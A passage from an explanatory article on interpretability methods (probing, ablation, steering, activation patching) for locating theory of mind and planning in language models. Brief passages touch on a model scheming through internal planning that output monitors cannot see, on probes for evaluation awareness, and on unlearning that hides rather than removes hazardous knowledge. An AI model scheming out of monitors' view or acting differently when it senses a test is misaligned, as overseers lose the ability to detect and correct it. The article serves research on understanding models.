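# Linking parts of AI models to theory of mind and planning by perturbing and probing them

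## What does it mean to link part of a model to an ability?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers design the training procedure, but they do not program the resulting abilities directly. A model may answer questions about a character's mistaken belief without anyone knowing which of its billions of numbers matter for the answer. Mechanistic interpretability studies these internal computations. "Perturb and probe" describes one family of its experiments rather than a standard algorithm. In these experiments, researchers read information out of a network, disable or alter chosen parts of it, and see how a test score changes.

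Researchers have studied theory of mind and planning by perturbing and probing parts of AI models. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others, and to reason from them. Planning is, roughly, choosing earlier steps for the sake of a later one. To assess a claim such as "these attention heads are responsible for theory of mind", readers need to know what kind of part it refers to, what relation it asserts between the part and the ability, and what score is used as a proxy for the ability.

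### The parts of a transformer

Most of these experiments use transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer converts each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, made up of several attention heads working in parallel, and a feed-forward block, which many papers call an MLP. Every block "reads" from the residual stream, a running total carried through all the layers, and "writes" to it by adding its output. Elhage and colleagues described transformers this way in 2021 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles.

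> text → embedding → residual stream → attention heads read the stream and add to it → feed-forward block reads the stream and adds to it → (the same again in every layer) → probabilities for the next token

Write h for the contents of the stream as it enters a layer. Leaving out a normalisation step, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_out = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

The stream at any depth is the original embedding plus everything that the heads and feed-forward blocks have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). This lets an experimenter easily remove one contribution, or swap it for another, and run the later layers on the altered total.

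An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens up to that point and brings across a transformed version of the information at the heavily weighted positions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, distinguish the pair of matrices that determines where a head attends from the pair that determines what it transmits. A feed-forward block processes each position separately.

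All these blocks consist of parameters, which are numbers learned during training that then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers that change with the input. A unit is one coordinate of the vector of activations that a layer outputs. Many papers call units neurons, but Zhang and colleagues use "neuron" only for single values inside the feed-forward block. A component is any part that researchers can single out, whether a unit, a head, a parameter, a whole layer, or a direction in activation space, which is a fixed mixture of many units. A subnetwork is a set of components that researchers test together.

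That list includes directions because the architecture's own parts may be the wrong units to study. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally decompose into these parts, since single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. An experimenter who switches off one unit to remove "belief" may also impair other abilities.

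### Present, used, needed

Linking a component of a model to an ability can mean at least three things: the component contains information relevant to the ability, the model uses that information, or the ability fails without the component. People easily confuse these claims, though none of them guarantees the next.

An experiment on rhyme shows that information can be present in a model without being used. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave language models the first line of a couplet, ending for instance in "fright", and trained probes on the activations at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a piece of information from activations, in this case the word that would end the second line. In the largest models of three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, the probes did much better at the line break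 than at later positions, so the activations there contained information about the coming rhyme.

Ma and Rui then used an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, to replace the activations at the line break with activations from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. The second line switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B, but almost never in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. The Qwen and Llama models kept relying on the rhyme word itself, and the information at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme even though it was readable. The patching figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 63% has a wide interval (48% to 78%), but the difference between the models is far larger than that uncertainty.

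Philosophers make much the same distinction. Harding's *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (2023), discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), includes a "use criterion", under which a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses that information to perform its task. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) lists three criteria for representation and notes that standard probing supports only the first. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), information counts as used if performance drops when an intervention removes it.

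That last definition treats use and dependence as the same thing, but a model can use a component without depending on it. Suppose two attention heads both carry a character's belief to the end of a story, where later layers use both. Disabling one may not change the score, because the other suffices, even though the model was using both. The score can also collapse when an experimenter disables a component that carries nothing about beliefs, because the model needs that component to produce coherent text. A drop in the score therefore means little until one knows what else dropped (selectivity) and what effect the same damage has on randomly chosen components (the random control).

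| Claim | What bears on it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Probing | A probe reads it correctly from activations outside its training set |
| The model uses it | Perturbing the content, by interchange intervention or by steering (adding a chosen vector to the activations) | The answer changes to fit the new content |
| The ability depends on the component | Ablation (disabling the component), with scoring before and after | The score for the ability falls, and falls more than under a random control |

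Scoring alone bears on none of the three, because it shows only whether the model's answers are right, not where they come from. It is used to measure the effect of a perturbation.

Barez and colleagues define the causal claims in terms of necessity and sufficiency. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Their test for sufficiency is weaker than this definition because the rest of the network keeps running. The researcher takes an input that lacks the crucial information, patches in the component's activation from an input that has it, and checks whether the behaviour appears. If it does, the component can supply the missing information, but it may still need the rest of the network to produce the behaviour.

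### Lesions and dissociations

The logic of ablation is older than language models. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how clinical neuropsychology mapped brain functions by observing how language breaks down after a local injury. If damage in one place abolishes a skill, the skill presumably needed something there. But an injury can also make a patient worse at nearly everything, so the skills that remain are as important to this inference as the one that was lost.

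A single dissociation is a case in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across disciplines, cites the fusiform face area, a brain region where lesions impair face recognition but leave other visual abilities intact. (Electrical stimulation of the same region produces face-like percepts, a rough counterpart of steering.) A single dissociation may only reflect a difference in difficulty. Perhaps telling faces apart is harder than telling chairs from tables, so mild general damage affects face recognition first.

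A double dissociation addresses that worry by adding a second lesion with the opposite effect. Damage to A impairs the first task but not the second, and damage to B does the reverse. A difference in difficulty alone cannot produce both patterns. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results of this form in six models. Disabling the neurons most selective for language tasks disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The models then made errors in syntax and word form, but their reasoning remained largely intact. Disabling neurons selective for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. The description of the errors comes from a qualitative reading of the outputs, so it is weaker evidence than the percentages.

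A double dissociation shows that two abilities depend on different components to different degrees, which is often all a researcher needs. It does not prove that the network contains separate modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites a 1993 result by Plaut and Shallice, in which graded damage to an artificial network without separate modules still produced crossed deficits.

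*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to theory of mind in 20 models. It predicts that disabling the subnetwork that responds to mental-state content will lower theory-of-mind scores, and lower them more than disabling a control subnetwork does, but will not change basic language scores.

### The false-belief task and its twin

All of this needs a score. The usual test of theory of mind is a story about someone who is wrong. Wimmer and Perner introduced the task in 1983, and Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith followed in 1985 with the version known as the Sally-Anne test. Variations on it have become the standard benchmark for language models, according to Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*. A false-belief item runs like this:

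> Maxi puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is outside, his mother moves the chocolate to the green cupboard. Maxi comes back in and wants his chocolate. Where will he look for it?

The right answer is the blue cupboard. The true-belief twin keeps the cupboards, the move and the question, and changes only what Maxi knows:

> Maxi puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard. He stays in the kitchen and watches his mother move the chocolate to the green cupboard. Then he goes out to play. Maxi comes back in and wants his chocolate. Where will he look for it?

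Now the right answer is the green cupboard. The joint score is the share of stories for which a model answers both versions correctly. Some simple ways of answering show why the pair matters:

| How the model answers | False-belief items | True-belief items | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the real location | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always names the original location | 100% | 0% | 0% |
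| Picks one of the two at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Goes by what the character saw | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The models in the first two rows ignore Maxi, yet each has a perfect score on half of the test. Averaging the halves does not help, because both models then get 50%, the same as guessing. The risk of being misled grows when someone perturbs the network. For example, steering might make a model that always names the real location always name the original one instead. Its accuracy on false-belief items would rise from 0% to 100%, as if it had gained a theory of mind, but its joint score would stay at 0%.

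A high joint score rules out fixed answers but not every shortcut. *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) describes Harold, who wants lunch from a food truck that has moved since he last saw it. An observer could learn from watching Harold that he goes to the last place he saw the truck, and use that rule to predict where he will go. The rule mentions no beliefs or desires, yet it would also predict Maxi's behavior correctly in both versions. For Ho and colleagues, theory of mind proper is a causal model of how perceptions, beliefs and desires combine to produce actions, and it is useful in situations that no such rule covers. Wagner and colleagues object that these questions make it obvious that someone's beliefs are at issue, so the tests leave out a step that people have to take for themselves, which is deciding whether to think about another mind at all.

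Looking inside the model can narrow the options. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with Maxi in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. A probe can test whether the activations encode where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is. If an intervention then shifts the encoded belief from the blue cupboard to the green one, and the model answers that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, the encoded belief probably plays a causal part in the answer. They add that such causal evidence is still scarce.

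### Internal planning

Planning is harder to define because the word covers so much. Ho and colleagues define it as using a model of the world to simulate the consequences of possible actions and choosing the action with the highest expected value. Research on language models mostly uses a less demanding definition, in which internal planning means representing a later output or action and using it to choose the earlier steps that lead to it. This definition doesn't require the language model to compare alternatives.

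*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two conditions. The first, forward planning, requires the model to have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word. The second, backward planning, requires the same representation to cause the model to produce a context that fits the word. The paper's simplest example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". The model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun, but the right choice depends on the noun. If a representation of "accountant" is already active before the article and causes the model to write "accountant" later, it meets the first condition. It also meets the second if it makes the model more likely to write "an".

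The second condition rules out many cases. A probe could predict the later outputs of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though the model does no planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin by the time it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin" later. But the model would have said "is" anyway, so this example doesn't meet the condition either. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets the same requirement. It counts an internal feature that encodes a future token as planning only if changing the feature also alters tokens that come before that token.

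Writing out a plan differs from planning internally. The written steps become part of the model's input, and the model can follow them as it would follow a user's instructions, without having represented the goal internally before it started writing. Internal planning leaves no text to read, which Hanna and Ameisen consider a safety risk because a model could scheme without alerting those who monitor its output.

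Success on a planning benchmark doesn't settle the matter either. A model can produce a valid sequence of moves because it has memorised similar ones, or because it worked through the options in writing. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests on the Qwen-3 family, the smallest models always chose "a", so they got full marks wherever "a" was right and none where "an" was. This is the planning counterpart of always naming the green cupboard. Failure can also be misleading. The 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models missed many cases of "an", yet they contained features for the planned noun. When the researchers multiplied those features' activations by five, the models became much more likely to choose "an" correctly.

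## What can a probe show about an ability?

Probing is the cheapest experiment in this family. It needs only a model's activations and a label for each input, and it leaves the model as it was. Most studies use logistic regression. Write h for the activations at one layer and one token, and y for a label that is either 1 or 0. The probe computes

P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

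Here w holds one weight per unit, b is a single number, and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. Training chooses the w and b that make the correct labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. The probe predicts 1 whenever w · h + b is above zero. Since w has as many entries as h, it is also a direction in activation space, and researchers often reuse it to perturb the model.

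### One run

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations contain where Maxi thinks his chocolate is. She collects several hundred stories of this kind, varying the names, objects and containers, and pairs each with a matching true-belief version. She labels a story 1 if the character thinks the object is still in its first place and 0 if he knows that it has moved. The model reads each story, and she saves one layer's activations at one token. This is often the last token before the answer, because the attention heads can have gathered information from the whole story by then. She trains the probe on some of the stories and measures how accurately it predicts the labels of the rest. Repeating this for every layer shows how the probe's accuracy changes with depth in the network. Studies of belief such as *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) and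 *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) work at a finer scale and fit a separate probe to every attention head.

Many papers report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random example labelled 1 higher than a random example labelled 0, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

All versions of a story have to stay on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise the held-out score partly reflects similarity to stories in the training set. Picking the best layer or head also inflates the result. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) rechecked published scores for "evaluation awareness", which measure how well a direction in a model's activations separates test prompts from ordinary use. Noël scrambled the labels used to define the direction and then took the best layer, as the original work had done. For one small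 model with a published AUROC of 0.71, the directions from scrambled labels reached about 0.65 or 0.71, depending on the prompt format.

### Learning the task instead of reading the model

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so the probe itself may learn the task. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, each word needs a label such as noun or verb. A probe could identify each word from the activations and memorise its usual tag. High accuracy would then show that the activations identify words, but not that they encode grammar.

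Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. The language model has no reason to encode these arbitrary tags, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. They tried several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

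| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones, so the larger probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on real and random tags "selectivity", which is unrelated to the selectivity of a perturbation. Measuring this gap can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may just reflect that it makes words easier to identify.

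A simpler check is to shuffle the labels at random and repeat the whole run. No rule then connects the training stories to the held-out ones, so the score should fall to chance. If it doesn't, something has leaked between the two sets. A finer version shuffles labels only within groups that a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether patching in a state from a written chain of reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by reading the position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

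### The text may give the label away

These controls don't help if the wording reveals the label. In the Maxi pair, the word "watches" appears only in the true-belief version. A program could label both stories correctly by searching for that word, without using a language model. A probe can do the same because activations carry information about the words in the prompt.

A probe can score well by learning the layout of its training examples, as Devbunova (2026) shows in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. It classed 98.8% of the benchmark questions as "evaluation", but it also put 94.5% of user requests in that class once another model had rewritten them in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice. When the training data contained both formats in both classes,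 the error on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%.

The problem can be exposed by a text-only baseline, which is a classifier that uses the same labels and split but takes only the prompt as input. Noël found that counting words separated the two classes of a common evaluation-awareness dataset with an AUROC of 0.993. The same classifier scored near chance (0.515) on shuffled labels, so a shuffled-label check alone would not have revealed the problem.

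How impressive a probe's result looks depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), the best probe for classifying ten emotions reached 63.6%. Guessing gives 10.0% and shuffled labels gave 10.6%, but a classifier using word statistics got 54.6%. The probe therefore beat shuffled labels by 53 points, but only 9 of those points need the model's activations.

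Activations sometimes contain much more information than can be extracted from a query's wording alone. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses probes to predict which capabilities a query requires, and includes 220 queries with misleading surface cues. The probes got all three labels right for 60.45% of these queries, compared with 35.91% to 38.64% for three text-only classifiers.

When a text-only baseline is strong, a probe's accuracy gives little reason to think the model has inferred anything beyond the wording. The model may still contain the information, though. Activations are computed from the text, so a good enough text classifier could match any probe.

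### When probes and interventions disagree

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, combined most of these checks with an intervention. Their agent gets a short instruction, such as to ship the draft for Sam, and a workspace with three items, and must either act or ask a question. Scenarios come in pairs with the same instruction but different items, so the request is clear in one and ambiguous in the other. The five model families they studied often asked a question even when only one item fitted the request.

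Probes at the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model was about to ask, with an AUROC between 0.997 and 1.0 at the best layers in every family. A text-only baseline, which used the words of the prompt and a few facts about the items, reached 0.93 to 0.99 on the Qwen model. The baseline's high score isn't surprising, because the agent always produced its most probable output, so the prompt alone determined what it would do.

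The intervention was more informative. The researchers moved each activation along the probe's direction w, past the value typical of episodes in which the model acted, and changed nothing else. This turned 72% to 100% of the unneeded questions into actions, depending on the model family. Pushes along random directions changed at most one episode in 74, but those pushes were weaker. At the weaker strength, the probe's direction changed 75% of cases in Phi-4 and only 12% to 20% in the other four families. The effect also depended on the layer. In Qwen, the strong push changed no cases at layers 12 and 20, 23% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 28, although probes could detect the coming decision at much earlier layers.

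A separate probe classified the request as ambiguous or clear. The paper calls this the model's belief, although it concerns the request rather than anyone's mind. In four of the families, this probe indicated "clear" even when the model went on to ask a question. Pushing the activations further towards "clear" removed one of 74 questions in Qwen and none of 76 in Gemma. Pushing them towards "ambiguous" produced almost no new questions, though that test had only 13 cases in Qwen and 12 in Gemma. The ambiguity probe therefore found a direction that is easy to read but has almost no effect on the decision to ask, whereas the other probe found one that changes that decision in the same models.

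*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split between two models that handle both text and images. The team asked whether such models use visual representations to solve spatial problems in plain text. For each model, they computed the direction from its average activation for images to its average activation for text. They then compared a navigation task, in which the model follows written directions, with a task in which it evaluates Boolean expressions.

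An ordinary probe distinguished the two tasks with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B. This does not show where spatial reasoning happens, because one task is full of words like "left" and the other of words like "True". A narrower probe, which used only each activation's position along the image–text direction, reached 100% at layer 5 in Chameleon. In BAGEL, it reached 73% with the direction from the pathway that interprets images, clearly better than with random directions.

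| | Chameleon-7B | BAGEL, image-understanding pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the narrow probe | 100% | 73% |
| Extra damage to the spatial task when the direction is removed | 33.2 points | −7.3 points, within the range of random directions |

In Chameleon, removing the direction cut navigation accuracy by 27.6 points, while Boolean accuracy rose by 5.6. In BAGEL, the removal did no selective damage. Removing 16 directions at once hurt BAGEL's performance, but more on the control tasks than on the spatial ones. A direction taken from BAGEL's other pathway, which generates images, had a selective effect of 16.8 points. Therefore, one way of reading BAGEL failed, but this does not show that the model ignores spatial information.

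To avoid the vocabulary problem, Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained probes on navigation items alone, predicting whether the route ends ahead of or behind its start. Accuracy was 84% in Chameleon and 83% in BAGEL, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. A third model, Emu3, reached 90% on this probe but answered fewer than a fifth of the same items correctly. The researchers conclude that Emu3 has the information but fails to use it. That may be right, but the probe worked best at Emu3's embedding layer, before most of the model's processing, so simple cues in the wording may account for part of the 90%.

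There is also a geometric reason for such mismatches. Suppose one unit carries a signal plus some noise, and a second unit carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise. Half of its weight then falls on a unit that has nothing to do with the signal, and a push along w is partly wasted there. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the effect in three language models with a family of directions

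w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, Σ describes how activations vary within a class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for that variation, and a very large λ leaves just Δμ. The directions that read truthfulness best changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as Δμ did, at equal side effects on unrelated text. For sentiment the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, so the size of the problem depends on the concept.

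### Probing first or perturbing first

Most of these studies probe first and then perturb what the probe found. This can show that the information a probe reads affects the output, as it did for the decision to ask. It also saves a lot of computation, because researchers don't have to perturb every layer and head. But it favours information that is easy to read, and the place where a probe works best may not be the one that affects the output most. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained models to track how deeply brackets nest. In Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model, the probe did best at layer 11, but removing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7, where accuracy fell by 30 points on average, compared with less than one point for a random direction.

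Researchers can also perturb the model first and then train a new probe on the altered activations. Jiang did this after removing a probe's direction, and the new probe was almost always as accurate as the old one. The activations can encode the label in two places, as with the two attention heads that both carry a character's belief, and the new probe reads the copy that remains. Because the information is still there, the change in the model's score can't show whether the model needed it. The same doubt applies to the ambiguity probe of Zavattari and colleagues, because they perturbed one direction and the model may get the information from others.

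Jiang then removed directions one at a time until probes failed or the number of directions reached a set limit. On two simple tracking tasks, deleting a single direction had removed at most 4.9% of the above-chance accuracy. Deleting the whole set removed between 78% and 98% of it in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 4%.

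Perturbing first doesn't depend on a probe to choose the target, so it also suits heads or units that a researcher picked for other reasons. Imagine that ablating some heads lowers a model's joint score on Maxi stories. A new probe for Maxi's belief, placed after the ablated heads, helps to say what kind of damage this was:

| Joint score | New probe | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | At chance | The ablation removed the readable belief, and the model may have needed it |
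| Falls | As good as before | The belief is still there, and the damage lies in how the model uses it or produces an answer |
| Unchanged | At chance | The model manages without the form of the belief that the probe reads |
| Unchanged | As good as before | The ablation left the belief in place, so the result says nothing about whether the model needs it |

After removing 23 directions from a network, Jiang found that it still solved its task as well as before, even though a new probe failed, getting 51% on a two-way label. The network was presumably using the information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

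## What do ablation and steering add, and when do they mislead?

Interventions can test whether a model uses the information that a probe reads, but they rarely change only what the experimenter intended. For example, setting an attention head's output to zero removes the information the head carries, but can also remove a constant that later layers rely on.

### The interventions as formulas

Write a(x) for the output of a component, such as an attention head, when the model processes input x. An ablation replaces it with something that has nothing to do with x:

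- zero ablation: a(x) → 0
- mean ablation: a(x) → ā, the average output over many inputs
- resampling ablation: a(x) → a(x′), the output for a randomly chosen input x′

Suppose a unit has the value 9.5 when Maxi expects his chocolate in the blue cupboard and 10.5 when he expects it in the green one. Only the difference of 1 carries information about his belief. Zero ablation removes that difference, but it also lowers the unit by about 10, to a value that later layers have never received. Mean ablation sets the unit to 10, which removes the difference while shifting the unit by only 0.5. Resampling sets it to 9.5 or 10.5 at random. Both values are normal, but the sampled one may conflict with the information other components carry about the same story.

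*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces zero ablation of heads to Michel and colleagues (2019) and describes mean ablation as a way to make unusual activations less likely. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a third option, optimal ablation, which uses the replacement value that causes the least distortion.

The choice between resampling and mean ablation can change a score substantially. If this unit is the model's only source of information about Maxi's belief, resampling from a balanced set of stories gives it the right value half of the time. The model then does no better than guessing, and its joint score is about 25%. Mean ablation gives the unit the same value for every story, so the model may always name the same cupboard, which would give a joint score of 0%.

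Researchers can also change the parameters. For a matrix of parameters W,

W → M ⊙ W

where M is a grid of ones with zeros at the chosen places, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. More generally, an experimenter can add any change ΔW, for example through further training. Such a change affects every later input, and a lower score afterwards does not show that the information has gone. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that had undergone "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget something, in this case hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

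To remove a direction v of length one from the activations h, researchers subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h → h − (v · h)v

Every input then has the value zero along v, which makes this the counterpart of zero ablation. A variant that sets every input to the average value along v is the counterpart of mean ablation.

Steering adds a vector instead. The usual choice is the difference between two average activations:

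v = μ₁ − μ₀ and h → h + αv

Here μ₁ might be the average over stories in which the character knows about the move, and μ₀ the average over stories in which he doesn't. The number α sets the strength. At α = 1, steering the stories in which he doesn't know moves their average from μ₀ to μ₁. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. Removing a direction erases the differences between inputs along v, whereas steering shifts all inputs by the same amount and keeps those differences.

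An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base x_b and a source x_s. The model processes both, and the experimenter replaces the base's activations at one place with the source's:

h(x_b) → h(x_s)

Exchanging activations gives a more specific prediction than ablation. If the exchanged activations encode Maxi's belief, the model's answer should change to the cupboard that fits the source story. Any other wrong answer would not be evidence that they do.

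Exchanging a whole vector also exchanges everything else that it carries. Geiger and colleagues devised distributed alignment search to find a smaller part, a subspace made up of a few directions, that can be exchanged on its own. Write Q for a matrix whose columns are k perpendicular directions of length one, and h_b and h_s for the two activations. The exchange is

h_b → h_b + QQᵀ(h_s − h_b)

Multiplying the difference by QQᵀ keeps only the part that lies in the subspace, so the rest of the base's activation stays unchanged. The researcher first writes down a small causal hypothesis, for instance that the model computes where Maxi thinks the chocolate is and answers from that alone. For each pair of stories, the hypothesis predicts the model's answer after the belief is exchanged. Training then adjusts Q, but not the language model, to make the predicted answers more probable. Finally,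 the researcher measures how often the model gives the predicted answers on new pairs.

### What each result supports

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The score falls after ablation | On these items, the model needs something about the component's normal output | Whether that is specific to the ability, or whether the replacement value did the damage |
| The score stays the same after ablation | The rest of the network is enough for this score | Whether the intact model uses the component |
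| The score rises after steering | A push at this place can move answers towards those that the test counts as correct | Whether the model normally uses this direction, and whether the ability improved or only the answers shifted |
| The answer fits the source after an interchange | The exchanged activations can switch the answer, given the rest of the network | Whether they carry the belief or something downstream of it, such as the chosen word |

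None of these results alone shows that an ability resides in a particular component. Zeroing the output of the embedding layer would ruin any false-belief score, but this wouldn't show that theory of mind resides there. Similarly, adding a large vector favouring the word "green" just before the output produces perfect true-belief answers without changing any representation of belief.

If ablating a component hurts performance, this shows at most that the component is somewhere on the path from the story to the answer, and many components may be on that path. For example, one attention head might copy the name of the character in the question, which the model needs to answer both the false-belief item and "What is the boy called?".

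### Activations the model never normally meets

Training shapes how later layers respond to the activations that ordinary inputs produce. If an intervention produces other activations, later layers may respond in ways they never do in normal use. Even mean ablation can cause this problem. For example, if a unit's activation is always either −1 or +1, its mean may be 0, a value that never occurs and that later layers were not trained to handle.

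*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of interventions, including patching and distributed alignment search, often push activations away from their natural distribution. This can be harmless, for instance when later layers don't use the part that changed. The paper calls the divergence "pernicious" only when it misleads, as when the altered activations switch on circuits that stay inactive on natural inputs. The output may then match the experimenter's hypothesis even though the model normally produces it through a different mechanism.

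One way to measure how unusual an activation a has become is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

where μ is the average of the natural activations and Σ describes how they vary together. It generalises the number of standard deviations from the mean. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score the outputs of other models), flags a patched activation when D exceeds 2. It classes a flagged patch as pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output, and as harmless otherwise.

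This is a useful but rough warning sign. For natural activations, the average of D² equals the number of dimensions. In a layer with 4,096 units, an ordinary activation therefore lies at a distance D of about 64 from the mean, so researchers have to set the threshold by comparison with natural activations. A large effect also doesn't show that a patch is spurious, since a patch that really carries Maxi's belief should have a large effect too.

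Smaller changes to activations are safer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues (cited in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*) showed that the measured effect of a patch includes interactions between components, which grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. This is a reason to swap activations between a false-belief story and its matching true-belief version rather than between unrelated stories. For steering, Luo and colleagues trained a second model on natural activations and used it to move steered activations back towards natural ones.

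### Other components can compensate

Compensation makes a component look less important than it is. Suppose the model's margin for the correct cupboard (the log-odds of the right answer against the wrong one) is 4, and two heads contribute 2 each. Disabling one head cuts the margin to 2, but the model still answers correctly, so measuring only accuracy would miss the loss.

Now suppose that one head contributes all 4, and that a later head contributes nothing while the earlier one works but adds 4 when it is missing. Even the margin now stays the same. To catch this, researchers can do the ablation twice. In one run they hold all later components at their original activations, which gives the ablated head's direct effect, here a fall of 4. In the other they let the later components respond, which gives the total effect, here 0. Then

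compensation = direct effect − total effect = 4 − 0 = 4

Freezing components also puts the model in an unnatural state, so the figure only estimates what the later head does.

In 2019, Michel and colleagues took BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and removed its 144 attention heads one at a time. Kadem and Zheng recount that most heads contributed little on the tasks tested. They also point out that common criteria for a faithful explanation assume that removing one component has the same effect whatever happens to the others. That assumption often fails in transformers, where heads interact through the residual stream.

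Removing heads together can expose redundancy, but testing every pair of BERT's heads would take 10,296 ablations, and larger groups would take far more. Researchers therefore tend to ablate a subnetwork they have already chosen for some other reason. Ablating a single neuron is even less likely to show an effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. An unchanged score after a small ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is not involved, much weaker than the evidence a selective fall gives that it is.

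### A learned subspace can work through the wrong pathway

Distributed alignment search trains its subspace to produce the predicted answers, so it may find any subspace that does so, including one that the model does not normally use. A small example shows how. Take three units:

- Unit 1 is −1 if Maxi expects the blue cupboard and +1 if he expects the green one, but later layers ignore it.
- Unit 2 is 0 for every natural input, although later layers would respond if it changed.
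- Unit 3 has the same values as unit 1, and the model uses it to answer.

The model's output is the green cupboard when s = unit 3 + 3 × unit 2 is positive, and the blue one when s is negative. In the base story Maxi expects blue, so the units are (−1, 0, −1) and s = −1. In the source story he expects green, so the units are (1, 0, 1).

Suppose the search covers only units 1 and 2 and settles on the direction (1, 1)/√2, which weights them equally. The two stories differ by (2, 0) in these units, and the part of that difference along the direction is (1, 1). The exchange therefore changes the base from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Now s = −1 + 3 = 2, and the model answers "green", as the hypothesis predicts. The reverse exchange works equally well. But the model never normally uses unit 2, and the exchange left out unit 3, which the model does use.

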